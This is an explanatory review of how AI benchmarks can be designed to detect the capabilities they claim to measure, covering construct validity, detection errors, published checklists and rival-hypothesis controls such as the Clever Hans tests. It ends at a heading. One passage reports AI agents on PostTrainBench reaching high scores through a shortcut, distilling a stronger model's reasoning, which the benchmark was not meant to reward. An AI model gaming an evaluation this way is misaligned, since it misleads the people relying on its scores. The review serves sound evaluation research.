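# Designing AI benchmarks that detect the capabilities they claim to measure, and the trade-offs with legibility and scale

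## What does it mean for a benchmark to detect a capability?

An AI benchmark is a fixed procedure for comparing AI systems. It consists of a set of tasks, the conditions under which each system attempts them, and a rule that turns the answers into a score. People read the score as evidence of a capability, which is an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, that extends beyond the tasks in the test. Developers use these scores to decide which version of a model to keep, and companies use them to decide which model to buy. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning*.

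### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, for example, is a popular set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes it as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model writes a short answer to each problem, and the scorer checks whether it exactly matches the correct answer.

Each task in a benchmark is called an item. For example, an arithmetic item might ask how many rolls a baker has left after filling six trays with eight rolls each and selling 31. The scoring rule gives one point for 17 and none for any other answer, however sensible the reasoning. The reported score is usually the percentage of items that earned a point.

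A benchmark score depends on the running conditions as well as the items, though leaderboard readers rarely see those conditions. They include the wording of the instructions, any worked examples that precede the question, the number of attempts and the computer on which the model's programs run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides these choices into the setup of the benchmark and the access to the model, and either can change the score. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, as many as 6% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability to solve them. Anthropic's system was shutting down each task's container as soon as it exceeded its allotted resources.

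Model rankings can also change with how a benchmark is run. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its own results for three models, which were shown no worked examples, with those in HELM, an earlier large benchmark study that had shown the models a few before each question. On ten benchmarks the two rankings mostly agreed, with a mean rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). On four others, where the model had to write a free answer that matched a label exactly, the correlation was only 0.25. Three models are too few to be strong evidence, but the likely cause is the formatting of answers, which has little to do with what those benchmarks are meant to measure.

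### From a score to a claim

Suppose that a model answers 450 of 500 word problems correctly. The safest conclusion concerns more problems from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this step out. For a model f and n items with questions xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, the observed error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where, in the simplest case, ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Here the observed error is 0.10. It estimates the expected error R(f), which is the average over the whole population of problems that the 500 came from. The estimate is sound if the items are independent of the model (its developers did not train it on them, for instance), if they are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. With 500 items, the usual 95% margin is about 2.6 percentage points either way.

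To get from a benchmark measurement to a larger inference, Freiesleben and Zezulka add explicit assumptions that, together with the measurement, imply the inference. One assumption, extrapolation, is that the result holds on other benchmarks for the same ability. Another, conceptualisation, is that the items and the scoring rule capture what people mean by the ability. Their main case is ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into categories. When other researchers rebuilt its image set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. This supported the claim that one model sorts images better than another, but not a claim about either model's accuracy.

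A larger set of items would not have supplied that support. As the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* explains, more items and tighter intervals give a more precise estimate of performance on the benchmark's own kind of question, but they don't show whether that performance extends to the capability. The further a claim goes beyond those questions, the more argument it needs. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, Salaudeen and colleagues would accept that as reasonable evidence that it can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, but they find it weak evidence for mathematical reasoning at the level of a human expert. People draw the broader conclusion anyway because, as Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, users care about whether a system can do mathematics rather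 than how it does on a particular benchmark, since its mathematical ability determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance.

### Construct validity

A ruler measures length directly, but *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) observes that a benchmark indirectly measures something abstract that has no definite metric. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, when testing for attributes such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a construct, meaning one that the tester postulates and assumes to be reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct, which for a benchmark is the capability.

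Their worked example still illustrates the reasoning well. Imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no further justification if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone offers it as proof that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a rival hypothesis is that the test might measure academic ambition. Further results can decide between the two. Ambition becomes a poor explanation if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and an established anxiety scale, but have almost no relation to social class or career aims.

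Researchers distinguish several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. A test has content validity if its items sample the whole field it is meant to cover. A test of mathematical reasoning made up only of shopping sums would lack this. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict a later outcome of interest, such as a model's error rate in real bookkeeping. Cronbach and Meehl described both alongside construct validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added convergent and discriminant validity. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with those from differently designed tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they correlate only weakly with scores on tests of different abilities.

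Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its subtests for remembering faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the subtest of the same type from an ordinary test of mental alertness. The results showed no sign that the test measured a separate social ability. Campbell and Fiske also warned that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so two tests can agree just because they share a format.

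Scholars still disagree about what makes a test valid. The Stanford AIMS Lab adopts a causal definition, under which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This is hard to show because the same correlations can fit several causal explanations, such as two related abilities or a single general ability behind both. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends the view that a capability gets its meaning from its place in a network of related capabilities, so researchers don't have to settle whether it really exists inside a language model. The dispute changes little for benchmark designers, who on either view need evidence that makes other explanations of a score implausible.

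### Three meanings of discrimination

Researchers often say that a good benchmark discriminates, and they mean at least three different things by it.

Detection most commonly means model separation, which is how reliably scores distinguish one model from another given the noise. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) bases its whole definition of validity on this. Its formula adds up how well each item discriminates among the leading models and includes a term for items that developers have seen or optimised against. An item discriminates best when its difficulty is close to the models' level. When the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate them.

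In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) instead seeks what he calls discriminative validity, a benchmark's ability to distinguish systems that have the capability from systems that reach the same score through what other writers call a shortcut.

A hypothetical example, adapted from a programming example in the Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter, shows how much these two can differ. A designer copies 1,000 word problems from a homework website and tests four models on them twice. Two of the models had the website in their training data. The designer later commissions 1,000 new problems of equal difficulty.

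| Model | Website in training data | First run | Second run | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| B | yes | 88% | 89% | 58% |
| C | no | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| D | no | 64% | 65% | 63% |

The original benchmark separates the models very well, with wide gaps and the same order on both runs. But it is nearly useless for judging which models can solve word problems, because A and B owe their lead to remembered answers and C is the strongest of the four. The two runs on the original items would not have revealed this.

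Discriminant validity, a term from psychology, concerns how benchmarks relate to one another. Desai and colleagues tested it with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as reasoning benchmarks agreed among themselves, so the two labels did not correspond to measurably different things. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, consistent with Campbell and Fiske's warning about method.

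The BBQ benchmark seems mislabeled. It is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered from the information given. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

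It is less clear how much such correlations show, because better models tend to be better at everything and Desai and colleagues did not remove that common component. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) examined it directly using scores for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and the four benchmarks meant to represent paid professional work did not form a separate factor. With linear methods, three factors still predicted scores on those four benchmarks somewhat better than one general index did, but with tree-based methods the general index predicted them better. Since the linear gain also appeared on the other eight benchmarks, Zhu concludes that one index misses some structure in the scores, but that this structure is not specific to professional work.

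None of these correlations can substitute for discriminative validity. The homework benchmark above might easily pass a discriminant test, since whether a model has seen one website may have little to do with its other abilities. Conversely, a reasoning benchmark free of shortcuts could correlate strongly with knowledge benchmarks because the same developers are good at training models for both.

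### The two detection errors

To say that a benchmark detects a capability is to say that its verdicts are usually right, and a verdict can be wrong in two ways. The benchmark may credit a system with a capability that is absent, or miss one that is present. If a system passes by scoring at least t, the two error rates are

false credit = P(score ≥ t | capability absent)

miss = P(score < t | capability present)

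Kalaitzidis's test for discriminative validity has roughly the same two conditions. A benchmark fails it if a system without the target mechanism can meet the criteria, or if the criteria cannot single out a system that has it.

If having the capability means solving at least 70% of new problems, a buyer who requires 85% on the original items wrongly credits two of the four models, A and B, and misses C. Moving the bar does not help, because any bar low enough to admit C also admits A and B. When shortcuts put the systems in the wrong order like this, changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and no threshold avoids both.

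Interpreting the error rates also requires knowing how common the capability is. If 20 systems in 100 have it and both error rates are 10%, then 18 capable systems and 8 incapable ones pass, so nearly a third of the passes are false. Factors unrelated to the capability can also change scores. Leaked answers raise them, while a strict answer format or a crashed container lowers them.

In practice, nobody can fully fill in the table's last column for a real capability. Cronbach and Meehl argued that construct validation is needed when no outside criterion is fully adequate. The two error rates therefore serve as a conceptual standard, and researchers can estimate them only where they have some independent grounds for saying which systems have the capability.

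### Legibility and scale

Besides validity, a designer wants legibility, which is how easily people who did not build a benchmark can understand its score, run the test and reproduce the result. The share of school problems that a model gets right is highly legible, since anyone can look at the problems and most laboratories can run them. Kearns credits public benchmarks with much of this value because others can verify the results independently and a clear metric is useful to policymakers as well as researchers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency's request for comments on a 2026 draft, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

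Scale is the number of items, models and runs a benchmark covers, together with the automation this requires. Designers want scale because small samples are noisy, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many items. They want legibility because a score that only the benchmark's makers can produce or interpret allows few comparisons. For years, designers got both by using text-only questions that were easy to grade, quick to do and answerable by human experts but not yet by models, a recipe listed in Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*. Leading models have now saturated many of these benchmarks, and departing from the recipe takes more time and money.

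The preference for cheap grading extends even to research on validity. Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that needed human graders or more than a single exchange with the model. They drew at most 1,000 items from each benchmark they included and used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors.

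## What requirements have researchers proposed?

A score alone cannot show which capability a benchmark detects, so designers have to supply other evidence. Since 2021, researchers have published at least eight lists of what that evidence should include. Most of the lists include a clear definition of the capability, items that represent it and an estimate of error. They differ on what else is required, especially on whether a benchmark has to show how a system reaches its answers.

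### What 445 benchmark papers report

The broadest evidence on current practice comes from a review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 papers published through 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

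One reviewer coded each paper with a questionnaire on the capability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer also coded a random sample of 46 papers. Their mean agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is only moderate, so small differences between the review's percentages mean little.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they intended to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Most of the capabilities (61.2%) were composites of several abilities, which a single score cannot separate. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items only from data that was easy to obtain.

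Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and without these a reader can't tell a two-point lead from noise. Some evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4% of the papers, but this count is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

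From these findings Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations, which they tried out on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K fares |
|---|---|
| Define the capability and its parts | The makers describe informal reasoning with basic arithmetic. They mention reading comprehension and logical reasoning as sources of difficulty, but do not separate the two. |
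| Measure only that capability | Slips in calculation also cost points. The makers gave their own model a calculator, but did not make it part of the benchmark. |
| Use representative items | Writers worked from varied prompts, and human annotators tested the result. Reworded versions of the questions would help. |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The makers created the problems from scratch. |
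| Prepare for contamination | The benchmark needs a canary string and a reserve of unpublished items. Models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind. |
| Compare models statistically | The makers report several runs with standard deviations. |
| Analyse the errors | The makers did not. Other researchers later classified the errors and used the result to improve models. |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | The makers compare it with earlier sets of maths problems, but do not discuss how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general. |

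A canary string is a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep a test out of their training data. Bean and colleagues suggest handling slips in calculation by having models give an expression and leaving the arithmetic to the scorer. The answer to the bakery problem described earlier would be 6 × 8 − 31. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but that its meaning becomes unclear when people treat it as a measure of "logical reasoning".

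Researchers who call for representative test items give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will do with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues based their recommendations on informed judgement, reading the coded papers and refining the list over five meetings. They did not compare benchmarks that follow the recommendations with benchmarks that ignore them, so the review shows how common each practice is but not how much it improves detection.

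### From a claimed capability to a test

A benchmark could follow all eight recommendations and still credit a system that finds the right answers by an unintended route. For Kalaitzidis this is the central problem. He argues that every benchmark contains a theory of the capability, whether or not its designers have stated one, and that developers who select systems for benchmark success gradually redefine the capability to match. His remedy is to derive the test from the claim before anyone builds the benchmark. The procedure has four steps:

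1. Specify the capability as developers describe it in technical work and in public.
2. Extract the theoretical assumptions behind that description.
3. Work out what those assumptions require of the system's architecture and its environment.
4. Check whether the proposed test can tell a system that has the capability from one that gets the same score in a simpler way.

His one worked example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for "autonomous learning", in which a system learns by interacting with the world without engineers managing its training. They proposed two overall tests. One compares how many trials a system and a person need to learn a new task, and the other counts the hours of exposure a system needs to reach a child's level of language.

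In the second step, Kalaitzidis traces the proposal to several older theories of learning. One is cybernetics, whose founder Norbert Wiener treated learning as the continuous correction of errors through feedback from the environment. The third step turns this into a requirement that the system's behaviour change as the environment responds. In the fourth step, the trial count fails because it records how soon a system succeeds, but not whether feedback contributed to that success.

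Two robots could each open an unfamiliar door on the fourth attempt, as quickly as a person would. Robot P tries techniques from a fixed list in order, and the fourth happens to work. Robot Q uses the resistance it meets on each attempt to choose its next technique. Counting attempts gives both robots a score of four, even though only Q learned anything from the door.

Kalaitzidis names five ways for a test to fail like this:

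- Proxy substitution: the test measures success on a task in place of the capability itself.
- Architectural indistinguishability: the score cannot reveal that a system's design rules out the claimed mechanism. Robot P has no link between its sensors and its choice of technique, for example.
- Context blindness: the tasks and settings vary too little to separate general competence from skill at one kind of task.
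- Criterion leakage: testers take a match with a human figure, such as learning speed, as a sign that the system learns in the same way.
- Approximation ceiling: the test stays within the conditions for which developers optimised the system, while the difference would appear only outside them.

The categories overlap, and the door test arguably falls into all five. They are more useful as prompts for designers than as a way to classify flaws.

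Kalaitzidis derives five design criteria for benchmarks of autonomous learning. A benchmark should include conditions that earlier training could not have prepared the system for, and check whether the system improves during the test. It should disrupt feedback and check whether learning suffers. It should vary the task, the environment and the social context unpredictably. It should compare the system's own choices, about which data to learn from and when to switch learning modes, with those of an externally controlled version. Finally, it should test the system under new conditions, not just on held-out examples from a familiar source.

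The feedback criterion would distinguish the two robots. If a tester switches off the robots' sensors, P still opens the door on the fourth attempt, while Q gets slower. Kalaitzidis suggests running such tests in open-world video games, where a tester can alter feedback and surroundings. He warns that a game could become another proxy if developers optimised for its scoring.

### Can behaviour identify a mechanism?

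Kalaitzidis's standard of discriminative validity is demanding because it rules out any benchmark that a system without the target mechanism can pass. Functionalists in philosophy of mind hold that a mental state depends on the role it plays, whatever physical or computational parts play it. They would object that no finite behavioural test can meet this standard.

The objection is that a lookup table could in principle pass any behavioural benchmark without having the mechanism. A benchmark with n items, including any that disrupt feedback, records n inputs and n outputs. For any system that passes, someone could write a table of those n pairs that gets the same score, and adding items would only make the table longer. Similarly, a third robot could pass the feedback test by combining P's fixed list with a rule to slow down whenever its sensors go blank. Read literally, the standard therefore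 rejects every behavioural benchmark, including any built on Kalaitzidis's own criteria.

The functionalist can also ask why the mechanism should matter. If two systems behave alike in every situation anyone cares about, there may be no further fact about capability to detect. Kalaitzidis anticipates this. He attributes an "implicit functionalism" to tests that treat systems with indistinguishable outputs as equally capable, and he replies that the theories behind the autonomous-learning claim arose in opposition to that idea. Developers who promise Wiener's kind of learning owe a test of it. (His label is a loose one, since many functionalists care about a system's internal causal organisation as well as its outputs, and could accept evidence from inside it.)

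This reply works only against people who make claims about mechanisms, as Kalaitzidis accepts. Developers could avoid the procedure by dropping the reference to Wiener and claiming only that their system learns new tasks quickly. That narrower claim is enough for many purposes. Salaudeen and colleagues cite an argument from educational testing that a test can be valid for a practical use even if its construct is poorly defined. For example, if Olympiad scores predict linear algebra scores, a user may rely on them without settling whether the problems measure reasoning or pattern recognition.

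The requirement is more reasonable if a benchmark only has to exclude the alternatives that are likely given how developers build and train their systems. Training on many simulated doors could plausibly produce Robot P, but the third robot is implausible unless its developers trained it to beat the feedback test.

Kalaitzidis's condition for being proved wrong points towards this weaker form. He says the framework should be rejected if its criteria fail to separate systems that have the mechanism from imitations, or if they do so no better than standard benchmarks. Critics would have to show that standard benchmarks predict the relevant behaviour in genuinely novel conditions at least as well as his criteria do. The framework is therefore judged by how well it predicts behaviour, a standard a functionalist could also accept.

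The experiment seems feasible on a small scale. Researchers could build several versions of P and Q, score them with both the trial count and the feedback test, and then give them unfamiliar kinds of doors. If the trial count predicted performance on those doors as well as the feedback test did, the framework would lose its main justification. Kalaitzidis has not run this experiment, and his paper tests no benchmark or AI system. He offers "candidate criteria, not validated benchmarks". He expects independent researchers who follow the four steps to reach comparable requirements, but he has not checked this. He counts disagreement between them as a finding rather than a defect.

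Researchers seem likely to disagree about the third step. Kalaitzidis holds that real-time feedback is impossible in a non-recurrent system with fixed weights, the numerical settings that training produces. But an AI agent with fixed weights can run a program, read the error message and change its next attempt. The agent's result would depend on whether researchers interpret that loop as feedback in Wiener's sense.

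### Requirements for the benchmark and its documentation

Other lists focus on how a benchmark is built and set no requirements about mechanisms. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) proposed an early one: benchmarks should be valid, have reliably correct answers, be large or hard enough to detect real differences, and discourage socially biased models. At the time, models had matched or passed human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two popular collections of language tasks, yet could fail simple tests of the same skills.

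Bowman and Dahl also set minimum conditions for validity. A benchmark's items should reflect the full range of language in the chosen field, plausibly test every relevant behaviour, and contain so few accidental clues that a system can't approach human scores without showing those behaviours. The last condition resembles Kalaitzidis's standard but concerns only behaviour. Bowman and Dahl conceded that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures an abstract task.

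They opposed a popular remedy called adversarial filtering, in which designers keep only the items that a chosen model gets wrong. This guarantees a hard test, but it can remove whole skills from it. If the chosen model handles negation well and sarcasm badly, the filtered test will contain plenty of sarcasm and hardly any negation, so a new model that is very bad at negation will lose very few points. A model can therefore top the leaderboard because its mistakes differ from the chosen model's, even if it makes just as many.

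Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, shifted attention from the finished benchmark to the reasons for each decision behind it. They adapted evidence-centred design, a method from educational testing that treats an exam as a way of gathering evidence about students. Designers first state who will use the benchmark and for what. They then work through five modules:

- Capability: what the benchmark is meant to measure.
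- Content: the pool of available items.
- Adaptation: the instructions, examples or extra training that each model receives.
- Assembly: which items from the pool go into the test.
- Evidence: how answers become item scores, and how those combine into a result.

In each module, designers have to describe their choice, justify it and support the justification with theory or data. Liu and colleagues turned this into a worksheet of 20 questions and applied it to three benchmarks: SuperGLUE, HELM and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users. The benchmarks' designers had usually described their choices but seldom justified them or gathered evidence. HELM's designers, for example, reused BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, without explaining why its questions would reveal bias. One of their bias measures counts words associated with demographic groups, such as the surname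 Gomez, and compares the counts with an equal split, but they did not explain why an equal split is the right standard.

Liu and colleagues relied only on the papers that introduced the three benchmarks, so they may have missed justifications published elsewhere. They acknowledge that the full process could be expensive and that designers might complete it as a formality.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) has the longest list, with 46 criteria drawn from published work and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), counts 19 criteria on documentation and 14 on design. Two reviewers scored each of 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on every criterion.

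MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, came last with a weighted average of 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the designers neither ran a model more than once nor reported statistical uncertainty. For 17, they provided no easy way to reproduce the original results.

Reuel and colleagues did not try to judge construct validity in these scores, which they say would take detailed analysis by experts in each field. They also weight all criteria equally, and concede that designers could raise a benchmark's score by meeting the easy ones first. GPQA's higher score therefore shows better design practice and usability by these criteria, but not whether its questions measure scientific reasoning.

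### Fitting the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues assess claims rather than benchmarks, so which evidence matters most varies from claim to claim. It depends first on whether the claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which can't. It also depends on whether the benchmark measures the same thing the claim is about and, if it doesn't, whether the two are linked through another construct.

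The evidence needed to interpret GPQA scores depends on the claim being made. For the claim that a model answers graduate-level multiple-choice science questions well, the main concerns are whether the items cover the subjects and whether the result holds in other settings. Expert authorship helps with coverage. A claim about answering scientific questions in general needs evidence that GPQA scores predict other results, such as marks in real graduate exams, and the paper that introduced GPQA supplied none. A claim about general reasoning needs the most evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues found it unclear whether GPQA measures reasoning or specialist knowledge and memorisation, and found no comparison with other tests of reasoning.

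Their approach saves some work for designers who make only modest claims. It also shifts some responsibility to whoever quotes the score, who may be a company or regulator that did not help build the benchmark. They insist that no checklist can settle validity once and for all, whereas Bean and colleagues offer their checklist as a practical tool. Bean and colleagues accept that not every benchmark will satisfy every item.

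Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that even an average score presupposes a theory of capability. They mean a statistical model that connects ability to answers, a different thing from Kalaitzidis's theory of the mechanism inside a system. The simplest is classical test theory, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

In practice, this means averaging over the items as if all were equally informative. Item response theory instead gives each item i a difficulty bᵢ and a value aᵢ for how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. With a single ability θ, the probability of a right answer is

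P(correct on item i) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two models with equal accuracy on the same items can then receive different ability estimates, because a right answer counts for more on an item that separates models sharply.

Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills. For example, the item 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A system with both skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A system that lacks either skill answers correctly with probability g, by guessing or using a shortcut. The parameter g accounts for shortcuts explicitly, but the evaluator still has to decide which skills each item requires.

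Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven small open models on eight language tasks, each with several wordings. Average accuracy and item response theory produced mostly the same ranking of the seven models, but estimates of particular skills were less stable. In one skill model, poor results on a movie-recommendation task counted as weak social reasoning because the model included no other skill that could explain them. A second skill model also included world knowledge, which accounted for part of the errors, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

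Jo and Wilson drew up both skill maps themselves and don't claim that either is correct. Their experiment still shows that a statement such as "this model is weak at social reasoning" can depend on an assumption that most papers never mention. They want evaluators to record such assumptions on an "Evaluation Card" that covers what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation matter, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory.

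Jo and Wilson also consider objections from researchers who regard benchmarks as rough engineering tools that should be quick and simple, and from those who care only about predicting results in real use. They reply that both groups still make assumptions, and that stating these assumptions need not slow anyone down. Their own results give the first group some support, though, because a team that only wants to know which of two models is better on a task would usually have reached the same answer from average accuracy.

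### Which requirements have evidence behind them?

Most of the studies above measure how many benchmarks meet a requirement. There is much less evidence on whether meeting a requirement makes a benchmark better at detecting a capability.

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) examines content coverage with a search tool for about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. A user describes a task, the tool retrieves the closest items, and a language model judges their relevance. For writing a function in Python, the model judged 86.7% of the retrieved items relevant, compared with 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. A "coding" score drawn from such items would mostly reflect Python. The exact percentages are uncertain because the model's judgements agreed only weakly to moderately with human annotators' judgements. An ordinary keyword search produced the same pattern, which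 suggests that the search method did not cause it.

Diddee and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks for the same skill rank models alike, by testing eight models on dedicated benchmarks and on related items from elsewhere. Some rankings agreed, while others partly reversed. The best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on text-completion items about the religion. But one of those items concerned how to learn about ancient Hinduism, which takes little knowledge of the religion. Such disagreement between rankings shows that two sets of items measure different things, and someone has to read the items to find out which set fits the claimed skill. The study documents gaps in coverage but does not test whether filling them would make scores more accurate.

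Requirements can also conflict. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, matched 13 proposed remedies to eight common problems and judged that no remedy solves them all. Secret test sets, for example, protect against contamination but do not make the items more representative. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the items, which conflicts with the openness that Reuel and colleagues reward. Gevers and colleagues combined the remedies into two checklists, one for building benchmarks and one for using them, but noted that little research examines how the remedies interact.

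The table compares the main requirements across the lists. Its last column separates evidence that a problem exists from evidence that the requirement solves it.

| Requirement | Main proponents | Where the lists conflict | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the capability | Bean and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Reuel and colleagues | Salaudeen and colleagues allow practical claims that rest on prediction, even if the construct is in dispute. | Jo and Wilson found that the choice of theory changed skill estimates more than model rankings. |
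| Cover the whole capability | Bowman and Dahl; Bean and colleagues; Salaudeen and colleagues | Filtering for hard items can remove skills that a representative test needs. | Diddee and colleagues found large gaps, but did not test the effect of filling them. |
| Keep items out of training data | Bean and colleagues; Gevers and colleagues | Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the items. | Lower scores on new problems like those in GSM8K suggest that contamination matters. |
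| Report uncertainty | Bowman and Dahl; Reuel and colleagues; Bean and colleagues | The lists agree. | The benefit follows from standard statistics, but only 16.0% of the 445 papers used such methods. |
| Compare with other measures of the same capability | Bean and colleagues; Salaudeen and colleagues | The comparison matters more for broad claims than for narrow ones. | Diddee and colleagues found that rankings sometimes disagree, for several possible reasons. |
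| Justify each design choice | Liu and colleagues; Bean and colleagues | Full justification costs time and money, and can turn into form-filling. | Case studies found missing justifications, but did not measure whether adding them improves detection. |
| Identify the mechanism | Kalaitzidis | Most lists stop at behaviour, and functionalists doubt that a behavioural test can go further. | Kalaitzidis proposed a test of the framework but has not run it. |

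## How can a benchmark rule out other explanations for a high score?

A benchmark can rule out a rival explanation by including a condition in which that explanation and the claimed capability predict different results. Rival-hypothesis coverage is the extent to which a benchmark does this for all plausible rivals. Kalaitzidis asks for such contrastive conditions, but the method is more than a century old and is best known from tests of the horse Clever Hans.

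### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German horse named Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1904 a commission that included two zoologists, a psychologist and a circus manager found no trickery, according to the online course provider FutureLearn. It then passed the case to a young psychologist, Oskar Pfungst.

Hans's owner, Mr von Osten, believed that the horse could hear a question even if the questioner only thought it. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that Hans did just as well when the questioner did not even say the question silently. Any help therefore had to reach the horse later, while he was tapping. To find out whether it came by sight, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. The questioner set a problem from beside the horse, out of view, then stepped forward into view and set it again.

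Hans got 2 of 35 answers right (6%) when he could not see the questioner, and 50 of 56 (89%) when he could. (In 11 other trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen anything.) A horse that could do arithmetic should have done equally well in both conditions. Hans wore blinders in both, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

An earlier attempt gave less clear results because the blinders were too small. In 39 of the 108 trials, Hans might have peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which raised Hans's apparent accuracy in that condition from 24% to about 53%. A control that removes only part of a cue can make a shortcut look like a capability.

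Pfungst eventually traced the cue to a tiny upward jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the right number. If this was correct, he reasoned, the jerk should accompany every success and be missing or badly timed when Hans failed. A questioner who held still on purpose should get wrong answers, and one who jerked on purpose should be able to stop Hans at any number. Pfungst reports that all these predictions held.

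### Listing the rivals

In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley made this reasoning systematic for studies of teaching. They checked 16 research designs against 12 common threats to valid inference, each a possible rival explanation for a result. They describe good design as the art of achieving interpretable comparisons, and keep it separate from significance testing. A significance test can show that a difference is larger than chance would produce, but it can't make up for a missing comparison.

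For a benchmark, the procedure has three steps:

1. List the ways to reach the score without the capability.
2. Work out what each of them predicts under different conditions.
3. Include a condition for which the predictions differ.

*What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by the benchmark developer shash42, suggests starting a list of other explanations by imagining a model trained on many similar items until it scores 90%, then asking what that model would still be unable to do. PostTrainBench, for example, gives an AI agent ten hours on one graphics processor, plus access to the web, to improve small language models. The easiest way to score well is to train the small model on the recorded reasoning of a stronger one, which the two leading agents did in most runs. A developer whose model is already the strongest can't use this method, so a high score may not be the sign of progress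 towards self-improving AI that people take it to be. Designers can also look for other explanations by consulting specialists, or by giving the benchmark's code to a coding agent and asking it to find exploits.

A single control rarely rules out several alternative explanations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns claims about mechanisms inside AI models, used three different controls for three kinds of evidence, and each revealed a flaw that the other two would have missed. The researchers specified every control before they saw the data it applied to, which kept them from choosing a convenient one afterwards.

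### How much a pass is worth

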